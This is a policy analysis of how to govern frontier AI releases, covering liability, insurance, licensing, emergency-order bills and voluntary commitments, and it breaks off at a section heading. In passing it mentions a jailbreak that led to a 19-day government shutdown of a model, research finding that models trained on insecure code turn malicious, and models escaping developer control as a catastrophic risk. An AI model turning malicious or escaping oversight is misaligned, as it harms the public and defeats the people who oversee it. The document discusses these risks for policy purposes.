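The condition about ability to pay matters most for disasters. *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2000) calls a precaution cost-justified if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in harm, and a $1.5 billion precaution would cut the chance to 0.5%. The developer can lose at most the $100 billion it owns.

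| | Society | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $500 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected loss without the precaution | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected loss with the precaution | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Saving from the precaution | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Cost of the precaution | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

The precaution is cost-justified, but a developer that counts only its own money will skip it unless it has at least $300 billion to lose. Even a developer with the full $500 billion would skip it if victims had an even chance of winning their case, since it would then save $1.25 billion in expectation.

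A limit on what the developer can lose also removes its financial reason to reduce harm above that limit. Cutting the harm from $500 billion to $200 billion would greatly benefit everyone else, but a developer that can lose at most $100 billion would lose that much in either case.

A developer that shares the aim of safety also cares about the $400 billion in harm that it couldn't pay for. In this example, it takes the precaution if it cares about a dollar of harm to strangers at least half as much as a dollar of its own losses. This is a fairly demanding standard for a company with shareholders, though some people who run AI companies may well meet it. The shared aim can therefore make up for some of the weakness of liability, but how much depends on how much the developer cares, which outsiders can't measure.

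### What insurance could add

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds little evidence that the largest AI developers would be unable to pay the claims against them, because they control enormous assets. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a stake in the subject but didn't fund the research.) The $100 billion limit in the example therefore probably understates what the largest developers could pay and fits smaller companies better. But the damage from some disasters would exceed any company's assets.

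Trout thinks that other things distort the large developers' incentives more:

- Developers are racing for market share and expect losing the race to threaten their survival, so they spend too much of their research budget on capabilities.
- A developer pays the whole cost of its safety research at the start, while its rivals can copy much of what it learns.
- An accident like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 would damage the whole industry's reputation, but the company responsible would bear only part of that damage.
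- Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident, and the most optimistic of them may take on the riskiest projects.

An insurer could correct some of these problems. It could raise a careless developer's premium, refuse to cover the developer, or inspect its safety practices. A manager who expects to leave in three years may ignore a disaster that is likely to happen in ten, but would still have to pay this year's premium. Insurers also fund safety research that all their customers can use. European rules require them to hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence, which forces them to study rare disasters.

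Buying insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer will pay for the damage (moral hazard). Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's pressure to be careful outweighs this effect. In some industries insurers have enforced safety codes and spread good practices, but in others they have charged too little in order to win customers, or encouraged companies to treat safety as a checklist and hide information.

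Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the developer's customers. It adds much less for small, frequent failures or defective products, because customers can leave a company whose product keeps failing, and the ordinary threat of a lawsuit provides most of the remaining incentive to avoid such problems.

The insurance that companies already hold leaves the catastrophic risks of advanced AI largely uncovered. Brokers expect existing policies to pay for most AI failures so far, such as false information or copyright violations. But the policies almost certainly exclude acts resembling war, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also cap the payment for any single claim, and insurers are adding more exclusions for AI.

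The example shows one reason developers might not fill this gap themselves. Insurance for the whole $500 billion would cost at least $5 billion a year without the precaution and $2.5 billion with it, if the risk recurred each year. A developer with that insurance would take the precaution to save on premiums. But an uninsured developer faces an expected loss of only $1 billion a year, so it has no reason to buy the policy.

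Trout responds by proposing compulsory insurance for a narrow set of catastrophic risks. Ideally, a few major developers would insure through one specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The law would forbid a developer from meeting the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer that covers only its owner, because the risk would stay within the company. In a mutual, each developer would help pay for the others' disasters, so it would have a strong reason to insist that they take care, though it would also have a reason to keep out new competitors.

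A requirement to hold liability insurance before releasing a model would be a pre-release control, and an insurer could nearly block a model by refusing to cover it. Someone who prefers liability because officials are slow or political might still accept this, since an insurer that is too lax loses money and one that is too strict loses business, unless it has a monopoly. But someone who objects to asking anyone's permission before release would also object to asking an insurer.

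A company that expects taxpayers to rescue it has less to lose, which would weaken both liability and insurance. *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Democratic representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters proposed a resolution urging Congress not to bail out AI companies or the banks exposed to them. They had in mind a collapse of the AI market rather than a company owing damages. The resolution isn't binding, and a later Congress might well rescue a company whose models ran hospitals and payment systems.

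### Making near misses expensive

In "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to make developers take account of harm they couldn't pay for. He argues that when a smaller, related accident happens, courts should make the developer compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would drop that condition here.

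Suppose the model in the example also has a 20% chance of causing a $50 million accident, a smaller version of the disaster. The disaster has a 1% chance of causing $400 billion in harm that the developer can't pay for, so the expected unpaid harm is $4 billion. Since the small accident has a one in five chance of happening, the punitive award has to be $20 billion for the developer to bear the whole $4 billion in expectation. If the precaution halves the chance of both events, it saves the developer $2 billion in expected punitive damages and $0.5 billion in expected ordinary damages. This $2.5 billion total equals what society saves, so the developer takes the precaution.

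The proposal depends on small accidents and disasters having the same causes. If they don't, the developer might spend its money preventing small accidents without reducing the danger of a disaster. And if a disaster comes without any smaller accident first, courts have no earlier case in which to charge the developer for that danger.

A court would also have to estimate the chance and size of a disaster that never happened, although liability was supposed to spare the state such forecasts. The court would at least have a real accident to study, which a regulator assessing a new model usually lacks. The award in the example is also 400 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that ratios above single digits will rarely satisfy the Constitution.

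### The bills of October 2026

Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, published a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, according to a news release that Targeted News Service carried. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue them. This would make it harder for developers to escape lawsuits, but would do little about a developer that can't pay after losing one.

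Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had announced their AI Agent Accountability Act a few days earlier. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to install reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Murphy wants the heads of AI companies to face prison if they don't develop responsibly. Prison can deter a person whose company has too little money to pay damages. But if liability depended only on what a company knew, the company would have a reason not to test its models. The words "had reason to know" should reduce this problem if courts expect a careful developer to look for danger.

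The bills also depend on victims finding out what happened. Eastland reports that on 9 October the administration's new AI task force told companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", but didn't specify the consequences of failing to do so. A clear duty to report incidents would make liability more effective without delaying any release.

Trahan doesn't treat liability as a replacement for controls, since she is also a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The Democrats who will control Congress from January are preparing bills on both independent testing and company liability, according to *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) similarly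 proposes that Congress confirm that AI companies are responsible for their products, as consumer law already implies, and pass a separate law on catastrophic risks from frontier models. Shavell's conditions support this division, because developers can usually pay for everyday harm and its victims can usually find them.

### Strengthening society's defences

The law can also try to make dangerous models less harmful once they are in use. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this approach, which they call resilience. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Moody's infers that insurers would then have time to learn about the risks, as they did with earlier technologies.

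Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing, in which emails trick people into giving away passwords or money, to explain why the best defences often lie outside the model. A model drafting a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a thief. An email provider can see that the same sender has written to a million strangers, and a browser can warn a user that a link leads to a fake bank. Making the model refuse such requests would also block honest users, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the defences at later points, such as email services and browsers.

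They also oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies, including licensing, that try to keep powerful AI in few hands. Such policies become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and they can make society more fragile because a flaw in one of a few permitted models would affect everyone who relies on it. Stronger defences still help if a foreign developer ignores American law or a thief steals a model. For the same reason, Castro would rather repair insecure computer systems than hold back models.

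Resilience requires spending on hospital capacity and software repairs, and it may require the state to order companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers. A policy that spares a handful of developers could therefore burden taxpayers and thousands of other firms. That may still be the better policy if the defences also work against ordinary hackers and natural epidemics.

Defences also take time to build, and attackers may not wait. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe applies mainly to careful institutions. The attack on Hugging Face began with a model that OpenAI was still using internally, before any outside institution had decided whether to adopt it. Anthropic combined stronger defences with a delay when it gave 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview before wider release. The argument from resilience is therefore stronger against a permanent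 ban on a model than against a short delay in which defenders can prepare. That delay would be shorter for software, which a company can sometimes repair in days, than for disease, since a new vaccine takes months at best.

### Harm that nobody could pay for

Damages and defences are of little use if a disaster is too large or cannot be reversed. At $10 million a life, an epidemic that killed ten million people would cause $100 trillion in harm, roughly the world's annual output. No company or insurer could pay more than a tiny part of that. Payment also would not answer the complaint that the victims never agreed to the risk. If a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue, so the threat of damages would give developers no reason for caution beyond their own wish to survive.

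Defenders of liability can point out that pre-release controls might not prevent such a disaster either. A test can miss the danger, a thief can steal the model before anyone tests it, and a developer abroad can release something equally capable. But when the harm is this large, even an unreliable control can be worth having. The model in the example carries $5 billion in expected harm without the precaution. A review that cost $200 million, including the cost of delay, would justify its cost if it prevented the disaster one time in 25.

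If the possible harm were $50 billion, with the same 1% chance, the review would be worth its cost only if it prevented the harm at least two times in five. A developer with $100 billion could also pay for that harm, so the threat of damages might be enough without a review. Once the possible harm far exceeds what any company owns, the threat stops growing with the harm, but even a poor test keeps becoming more valuable. The developer should still be liable for harm done by a model that passed the test, because otherwise the developer would have little reason to look for dangers the test leaves out.

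## The view that the state should not hold power over releases

A review that prevents one disaster in 25 can be worthwhile, but only if the people running it are trying to prevent disasters. An official with the power to stop a release could also use it to punish a company for its politics or to protect its competitors. People who oppose giving the state this power can therefore agree that a frontier model could help start an epidemic. They think the power is dangerous too, and that officials' good intentions are as weak a safeguard as developers'.

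### Why officials might misuse the power

In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the regulation they live under and shape it for their own benefit. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes several ways this could happen in AI. Under OpenAI's June proposal, which the essay examines, CAISI would develop its test methods with the developers, partly from measurements they supply. Khan thinks influence over those methods lasts longer than influence over the statute, because the methods determine which models count as dangerous. CAISI would also have to hire from the companies it tests, since few other people can do the work. A start-up would have to undergo audits and an evaluation just as it was catching up with the leaders.

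A captured agency with the power to block releases can keep a rival's product off the market to protect a company it favours. Without that power, it can help the company only in limited ways, such as by writing a lenient report.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries about political favouritism at least as much as capture. It expects a body that vets models to punish companies the administration dislikes, and thinks the risk is especially high for a product that can write political argument. An official who resents what a model writes about the president has a motive to find the model unsafe.

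The official may not need to use the power to influence a company. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Similarly, a company that knows one official can halt its main product has reason to please that official, even without a threat. But Pettit objected to arbitrary power, and his remedy was to make officials act on public reasons that people can contest. His argument also applies to developers, since the public depends on their goodwill if nobody can stop a dangerous release. It therefore supports limiting the state's power more than abolishing that power.

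Officials may also lack the knowledge to use the power well. Mike Sexton of Third Way, a centrist think tank, supports compulsory review but doubts that CAISI can assess models systematically on its $15 million budget. In *Check Before Launch* (2026), he asks for at least $100 million a year. Khan thinks the hardest part would be paying enough to compete with industry for experts. An agency that can't judge a model for itself may trust the developer. Or it may block whatever it doesn't understand, because people will blame an official who approves a model that causes a disaster but rarely notice the benefits they lose when an official blocks one.

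### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

The American government showed in June 2026 that it could stop a frontier model without a licensing law. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, a week after an executive order set up voluntary testing and ruled out compulsory licensing. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic said the rule was so complicated to apply that it had to shut the models down, so Americans lost access too.

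The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The models had been unavailable for 19 days.

The reason that became public, through the press, was a jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards). Sexton reports that another company discovered it and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. According to the headline of a *Wall Street Journal* article he cites, talks between Amazon's chief executive and officials triggered the crackdown. Anthropic said it had already tested the model with government experts, who had assured it that the model was safe. According to Cato, the government relied on verbal evidence to impose the controls, and nobody has reported an expert evaluation behind them.

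The government did not explain what level of danger would justify such an order, why it applied to these models and not others, or why it was later lifted. Fable 5 came back with new safeguards that limit what it can do and pass more requests to weaker models, but Sexton points out that the administration never said which changes had made it safe. Anthropic got the controls lifted through private talks.

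This may have been retaliation, since Anthropic had already fallen out with the Department of War. Sexton asks whether officials would have treated OpenAI the same way over a jailbreak of GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable. But he bases that judgment on how well the two models write software, which doesn't show that they were equally dangerous or had equally weak safeguards. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request, so Anthropic wasn't the only company under pressure. The known facts are consistent with either a grudge or honest panic over a real weakness, and a published finding would have helped outsiders tell which it was.

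### Two conclusions from the same case

Cato calls the result a "licensing system in disguise" and argues that a company that refuses the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable 5 case fits this argument poorly, because Anthropic says it cooperated with testing. The case suggests instead that passing the tests gave the company little protection.

Cato opposes the kind of approval that drugs need, but it thinks the informal arrangement is in some ways worse. A regulator acting under a statute has to tie its decision to specific risks, publish its reasons and allow an appeal. Cato therefore wants Congress to pass a law that applies only to significant risks and puts regulators under firm constitutional checks. It doesn't conclude that the government should have no power over releases.

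Sexton starts from the same complaints and concludes that every frontier model should have to pass a review before release. He argues that this would not create a government veto, because the White House already has one. He wants any decision to block a model to be temporary and as reversible as possible, and he would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first. Either CAISI or licensed private auditors could run the reviews. CAISI could use classified information more easily, but a future White House might use CAISI's authority against companies for reasons other than safety. Private auditors would be more independent of the White House, but the developers would pay them, so they might approve everything.

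Cato and Sexton agree on much of the procedure and disagree mainly about the default. Cato's statute would presumably allow a model's release unless officials found something wrong, while Sexton wants someone to judge the model safe first. The Fable 5 case doesn't settle this, because officials there used a power that had no published standard, so it is much weaker evidence of how they would use a power with clear limits.

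The case makes it harder to hold that the state should have no power over releases. Even if every licensing bill failed, the government would still have the export controls and other tools, such as declaring a company a supply-chain risk. Someone who wants officials to stay out of releases entirely would need Congress to remove those tools by law.

### Licensing and free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge freedom of speech, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. If releasing a model counts as speech, requiring a licence to release one looks like requiring a licence to publish. Mark and Scher (2025) examine this objection in *Governing AI R&D*, although they favour restricting dangerous models.

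The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a model's output is speech. Mark and Scher expect different answers for different parts of a model:

- The weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, probably have no protection, because they instruct a machine and people don't use them to exchange ideas.
- Training algorithms probably do have protection, since engineers write, read and discuss them.
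- A model's text is probably protected as the speech of the person using the model. Courts also recognise a right to receive speech, which Mark and Scher consider perhaps the best argument for protecting it.

One of their main precedents, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, was also about export controls. A researcher had written an encryption program, and the rules required a licence before he could publish or teach it. A district court agreed in 1996 that this restrained his speech. As Mark and Scher read the appeal, the judges distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a computer. The case doesn't bind other courts, and a commercial model is very different from an academic's program. But people who lost access to Fable 5 could have argued that the government had cut them off from speech they had a right to receive.

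Mark and Scher reply that a licensing system can be constitutional even if models are speech, provided that it follows proper procedure. They classify it as an administrative prior restraint, which courts have allowed with four safeguards:

1. The law gives clear standards for approving or refusing a licence.
2. Officials decide promptly.
3. The applicant can go to court.
4. The government has to justify a refusal.

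An outright ban on publication is much harder to defend. When the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, it had to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, and it failed. In 1979 a judge did block a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper printed similar material. The 1979 case supports Castro's doubt about blocking one company's model when others can release a comparable one.

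The legal standard for a licence also depends on whether it targets the content of a model's output. A rule that applies regardless of content only has to be substantially related to an important government interest. A rule aimed at particular content faces strict scrutiny, which requires it to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think a court could well apply strict scrutiny to a test for instructions on making biological weapons, because the test examines the content of the output.

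Mark and Scher think such a test could still survive. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two groups it had designated as terrorist. The government didn't have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States. Help with biological weapons seems at least as serious, but Mark and Scher admit that some judges may find the risk of losing control of an AI too speculative.

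A more difficult objection is that training has side effects. Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. So a developer that trains its model to pass a safety test might unintentionally change what the model says about politics. Mark and Scher answer that the purpose is to prevent dangerous conduct, and that better understanding of models could probably reduce the side effects. The first point should help in court, but the second is a hope about future research.

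The Fable 5 order would do badly against the four safeguards. Nobody published a standard, and Anthropic negotiated with officials when it might have expected them to prove their case. Mark and Scher's defence of licensing therefore supports much of Cato's complaint about how the government acted in June. But careful procedure takes time, and Mark and Scher think the biggest legal obstacle to licensing may be the rules for how agencies make decisions, which could be too slow for AI.

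### Six designs for a limited power

The main American proposals of 2026 try to limit the state's power over releases in different ways. Two are House bills, the FRONTIER Act and the American AI Security Act. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate draft. OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals in June, and Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill in October.

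| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block | On what finding | Deadlines | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | First order lasts up to 45 days; final order lasts 90 and is renewable | Hearing at the Commerce Department; federal court after a final order |
| Anthropic's June framework | The developer and an independent evaluator | An agency, perhaps only through a court | Missing or poor evaluation, or significant catastrophic risk | Left open | Fast court review |
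| Anthropic's October draft | Registered private evaluators | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Evaluators report imminent risk within 72 hours | A judge decides before any block |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency (NSA) | Release generally waits until the developer follows the NSA's recommendations | Serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological capabilities | 30 days, plus a possible 30; release allowed if the government is late | None in MeriTalk's account |
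| OpenAI's June proposal | CAISI | Nobody | None; CAISI only recommends changes | Set by statute; release allowed if CAISI is late | None needed |
| Senate draft | Commerce Department auditors, possibly | The federal government | Model judged unsafe | Under negotiation | Federal court |

None of these was law in December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, had gone to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. According to Lau and colleagues, the rewrite Trahan was preparing by 1 December would override only less strict state AI laws and add audits of AI systems that help build new models. The American AI Security Act had gone to the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

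Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the Senate negotiators had published no text by mid-September. Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that Trump suggested that week he wouldn't sign new rules because existing powers were enough. The companies' documents are suggestions to lawmakers. Any bill that hasn't passed lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its supporters would have to introduce it again.

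### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, as the U.S. House of Representatives published it, sets out its limits in the most detail. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to report it to the Secretary of Commerce. The process then has several steps:

1. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement that the risk is imminent. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
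2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide the case. The Secretary has to share the evidence and show that it supports the order.
3. The order lapses after 45 days at the latest, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order that states the facts and reasons.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but needs a new finding each time.
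5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The judge can set it aside only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

These steps would have prevented much of the secrecy around Fable 5. Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days. When the Secretary lifted it, the public would have seen a written explanation, with some redactions. The bill also forbids a second provisional order on the same facts.

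But they might not have prevented the shutdown itself. Before a final order, a developer can go to court only to argue that the law itself is unconstitutional. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, so a similar order could start and finish before any judge looked at the evidence. The hearing offers limited protection in the meantime, because the Secretary may choose the hearing officer. However, letting a judge suspend the order on its first day would also help a developer whose model was about to cause a disaster.

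The bill also makes emergency orders the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any other action taken for that reason, and the action would be unenforceable. But an administration could give a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, and the company would then have to persuade a court that this wasn't the real one. A broader clause would be harder to evade, but might also stop officials from using export controls for their proper purpose.

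Sexton makes the opposite complaint, that the bill requires nobody to decide before a release whether the model should go out, so a danger the verifiers miss can reach the public. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, also wants the government to be able to press companies to fix gaps earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Requiring imminence protects developers from intervention based on vague fears, but the danger of an epidemic may become imminent only when an attacker already has what he needs from the model.

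### Evaluators and judges in Anthropic's proposals

In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) suggests keeping the agency from acting on its own opinion of a model. The agency could step in only if one of four things had gone wrong:

1. The developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The outside evaluator was not qualified or independent enough.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
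4. The developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on further releases, and in extreme cases restrictions on models already in use. Anthropic also suggests that the agency might have to sue for any of these, with temporary emergency measures that would end if a court didn't uphold them.

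This would make it difficult to punish a company over a grudge, because an official would have to cite a failed evaluation. It would also prevent the agency from acting when the government knew more than the evaluator did. Suppose intelligence officers learned that a terrorist group was using a model to solve a problem in making a weapon. If the developer and a competent evaluator had both found the risk acceptable, the agency would have no violation to act on. Anthropic acknowledges the general problem and presents its safeguards as options that lawmakers can combine to strike different balances between the risks of unsafe models and excessive regulation.

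The October draft would make it harder for the government to block a model. The Commerce Department could not suspend one itself and would have to ask a federal judge. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, reach the same level of harm as a catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft bars every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model. Under those terms, the government could not have used export controls to suspend Fable 5.

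An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the draft represents the proposals in the June framework. That is true of the court's role, which the framework offered as an option. But the framework let an agency act on a "significant" risk, without requiring it to be imminent. It also covered automated AI research, which is not among the draft's grounds for a block. The framework suggested licensing evaluators or rating them and assigning them at random, while the draft lets them certify themselves.

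Supporters of stricter rules criticised Anthropic's draft bill within days. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the journalist Shakeel Hashim called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act because it lacked standards for evaluators and made it difficult to block a model. The draft let developers pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the easiest check at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Bullock was less hostile overall, calling it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done.

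Anthropic's draft bill would replace state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that Democrats have mostly resisted such provisions. Anthropic promised to rewrite this part because its wording was "not precise enough", but that promise doesn't address the complaints about evaluators or about how hard it would be to block a model.

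Anthropic had lost its best products for 19 days over evidence that the government never published, so it had good reason to want a judge involved first. It also has a commercial interest in making its models hard to stop. Whichever motive was stronger, involving a judge who can rule within hours would reduce safety only slightly, but a hearing that takes weeks could be fatal if thousands of people were using a dangerous model in the meantime.

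Under the Senate draft, the government could block a release before any judge reviewed the decision, and the company could then challenge it in federal court, according to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. A slow case could therefore keep a safe model off the market, whereas under Anthropic's draft the risk is that a dangerous model could stay on sale during the delay. The senators have also discussed letting the Secretary of Commerce demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable care. Without a definition of "reasonable", the Secretary would have a lot of room to treat companies differently.

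### Deadlines that let a model out

OpenAI's proposal would not give the state a power to block releases, so there would be no such power to abuse. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release and could recommend changes, but the developer would still decide whether to release them. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. Khan accepts that this keeps a single government censor from standing between a company and the public. But it also removes the only firm way to stop a release that poses catastrophic risks.

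If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release without penalty. The evaluation would therefore offer the least protection when CAISI was busiest. Khan would prefer a limited extension, or enough funding for CAISI to keep up.

The American AI Security Act has a similar deadline, although its review has more force. The NSA would have 30 days to examine a model and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before release, but MeriTalk reports that a developer could go ahead if the government didn't finish in time. Suppose four companies submit models on the same day, and the NSA can review only one at a time, at 20 days each. It finishes three within the 60 days, and the fourth company may release its model without a completed review. The deadline prevents officials from blocking a product by delaying its review indefinitely, but it also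 prevents them from blocking a dangerous model that way.

The choice of the NSA partly addresses the worry about expertise. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review. But the NSA belongs to the Department of War, which had fallen out with Anthropic. A company in that position might reasonably prefer a less expert reviewer with no stake in the dispute.

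### How many people should have to agree

Many of these safeguards require more people to agree before a model stays blocked. Suppose two out of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a single official stops 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. Now suppose that an evaluator, the Commerce Department and a judge must all agree to block a model, and that each decides independently and is as accurate as the official.

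| Out of 100 models | One official decides | All three must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models stopped (of 2) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Safe models stopped (of 98) | 9.8 | 0.1 |

The two extra decisions prevent about 9.7 safe models from being blocked and let through about 0.6 more dangerous ones. They are worth having if releasing a dangerous model is less than about 17 times as bad as wrongly blocking a safe one. If a wrongful block costs $500 million, a dangerous release would have to do less than about $8.4 billion in damage. Requiring all three to agree would then make sense for a cyberattack that does $2 billion in damage, but not for an engineered epidemic.

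These figures assume that mistakes are honest. If the official has a grudge against one company, the chance of a wrongful block could be far above 10%, and an independent judge becomes more valuable. If all three rely on the same test results, requiring them to agree will have less effect in either direction.

A better design may let one official act quickly but require more people to agree for the block to continue. The FRONTIER Act does this, as do the temporary measures in Anthropic's June framework. The remaining dispute is over how long the first official should be able to act alone. Forty-five days may not be much time to investigate a possible weapon, but a company could lose many of its customers before a judge heard the case. A shorter period with a fast hearing before an independent judge would answer more of Cato's complaint, but investigators who needed longer would have to persuade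 the judge with incomplete evidence.

Limits on formal orders also do little about informal pressure. OpenAI reportedly delayed GPT-5.6 because the White House asked it to, and a company that agrees to a request will rarely sue over it. Such requests can be more persuasive when the official making them has strong powers to block a release. But the White House made this request without a licensing law, so refusing to pass such a law wouldn't have protected OpenAI either.

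## Whether voluntary promises have held

A compulsory control is unnecessary if developers would do the same thing anyway because they had promised to. So it matters whether they have kept their promises, especially those they had a reason to break. Keeping a promise to hold back a model while rivals sell similar ones is much better evidence than keeping a promise to describe what a new model can do, because such a description is mostly advertising.

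### The White House commitments of 2023

Fifteen AI companies made eight promises to the Biden White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what the sixteen had done by the end of 2024. The researchers turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. A company earned a point for each "yes" supported by its own published documents. Two of the researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

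The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The averages for each promise vary even more:

| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and pictures so that people can recognise them | 92% |
| Report what their models can do, and the models' limits and risks | 64% |
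| Study risks to society, and protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Share information about risks with governments and each other | 53% |
| Apply AI to problems such as climate change, and educate the public | 35% |
| Attack their own models to look for dangers (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 23% |

The 92% score for marking AI-generated sound and pictures overstates compliance, because many companies met that promise only by not generating any. The eight that did generate them averaged 84%. The 23% score for protecting model weights is also uncertain. The paper's abstract gives 17%, and the difference comes entirely from Palantir, which scores zero in one count and full marks in the other. Protecting weights has the lowest score in both counts.

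Red-teaming is the promise closest to a pre-release control. Seven companies published evidence of internal red-teaming and eight published evidence of external red-teaming, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their testing covered all the dangers the promise listed. Every company, though, reported its model's capabilities, which customers want to know anyway. This fits the suspicion that companies mainly keep promises that require little extra effort.

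A company with a low score may still have kept its promise, because the companies never agreed to publish evidence, apart from the promise to report publicly. One that guards its weights well also has good reason not to explain how. Nor does a high score prove that a company made anyone safer. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because "protecting children" was too vague to support a stricter test.

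The scores also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish their evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already suited the promises better. OpenAI, for example, might have red-teamed its models just as thoroughly if it had never signed.

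### The Seoul commitments of 2024

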